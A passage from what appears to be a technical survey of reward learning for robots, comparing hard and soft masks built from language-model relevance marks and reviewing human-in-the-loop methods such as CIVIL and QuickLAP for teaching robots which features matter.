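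The researchers compared two uses of these marks. A hard mask sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. A soft mask leaves them in place but penalizes the reward model if its output changes when they do:

*penalty = Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|*

Here *m_j* is 1 if the language model marked number *j* as relevant and 0 if not. This is a consistency penalty like DrAC's, except that a language model selects which features the penalty covers.

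With perfect marks, the hard and soft masks both beat a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's marks, the hard mask did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft mask still helped. This is probably because the reward model never receives the numbers a hard mask removes, so more demonstrations can't correct the mask's mistakes. On average, the model without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the one with the soft mask, which also shows how useful a good assumption about relevance can be.

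How well the language model marked relevant features depended on the instruction. Precision is the share of features it marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, such as "stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by a language model using the demonstration | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

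Recall matters more than precision for harmful invariances, because the reward model learns to ignore each missed feature. Clarification made the marks more precise but didn't improve recall. With clear instructions, GPT-4o missed nothing, though the scene was small and every number in it had a written description.

A soft mask still differs from a belief that can be revised. In the earlier hue calculation, a penalty with a weight of 10 reduced the predicted difference between red and green from 1 to 0.38, even for an ideal network with unlimited data. Someone who began 95% sure that hue was irrelevant would eventually reach the right answer by updating on the data, but a penalty whose weight stays fixed relative to the data keeps pulling the two predictions together. To work like a belief, the penalty would need a weight that shrank as evidence against the invariance accumulated.

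*QuickLAP* (2025) comes closer to belief updating. A language model identifies which features a person's comment refers to, and this shapes the prior for the next update of the robot's reward. A second language model estimates how the weights on those features should change and how confident the robot should be.

### Relevance judgments from people

People can also point out what matters while they teach a robot. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets teachers put physical markers on important objects and describe them aloud. Dai and colleagues warn that training on images with varied colors can confuse a robot if the user wants it to handle objects of a specific color.

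One of their simulated tasks resembles the kitchen example with the stove light. The robot has to open a drawer if a bulb is on and move a sliding door if it is off. The bulb looks yellow when lit and white otherwise. A policy that used a frozen encoder trained with crops, flips and color jitter did significantly worse than *CIVIL*. This result is consistent with the encoder losing color information, but a policy based on a different pretrained encoder also did badly, so jitter may not be the cause.

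Explaining takes time that teachers could spend on demonstrations, so the researchers gave ten people five minutes to teach with explanations and five minutes to teach without them. Participants recorded about 11 demonstrations each without explanations and 9 with them. For the same amount of teaching time, policies trained with explanations did significantly better.

*CIVIL* still turns the teacher's judgment into a fixed assumption. The first stage of training blacks out everything except the objects the teacher identified, and the second trains the robot to extract the same features from full images. If the teacher forgot to mention the bulb, the blackout would hide it from the policy. The pilot by Peng and colleagues suggests that people often make such omissions when they have no help.

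The robot can help by naming the feature it is unsure about, but it shouldn't assume that this will produce a clear answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people demonstrated how to carry a coffee mug, with or without such an explanation. The explanation barely changed the average demonstration. When the uncertain feature involved the person near the robot, for example, its average value was 0.412 without guidance and 0.418 with the explanation, but the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099. People apparently responded to the same explanation quite differently.

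*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Participants chose between robot movements in 10 comparisons per task. The comparisons were selected with or without information about which feature was uncertain, and each participant worked both with and without an explanation that named the feature. A comparison aimed at one feature works like a contrast pair for the user and can provide more evidence than a random pair in which nothing relevant differs.

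In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), users correct the robot after deployment by typing what it did wrong, and the method changes the features that the robot's reward can use. The method had learned the intended reward by the end of a sequence of corrections. This suits preferences that nobody anticipated, but the user first has to see the robot make a mistake.

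In both of these studies, as in the one by Peng and colleagues, the researchers assigned participants a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The results therefore show how well people can communicate a preference they already have in mind, but not whether someone at home would think to mention the color of the pad before the robot put a cup on the wrong one.
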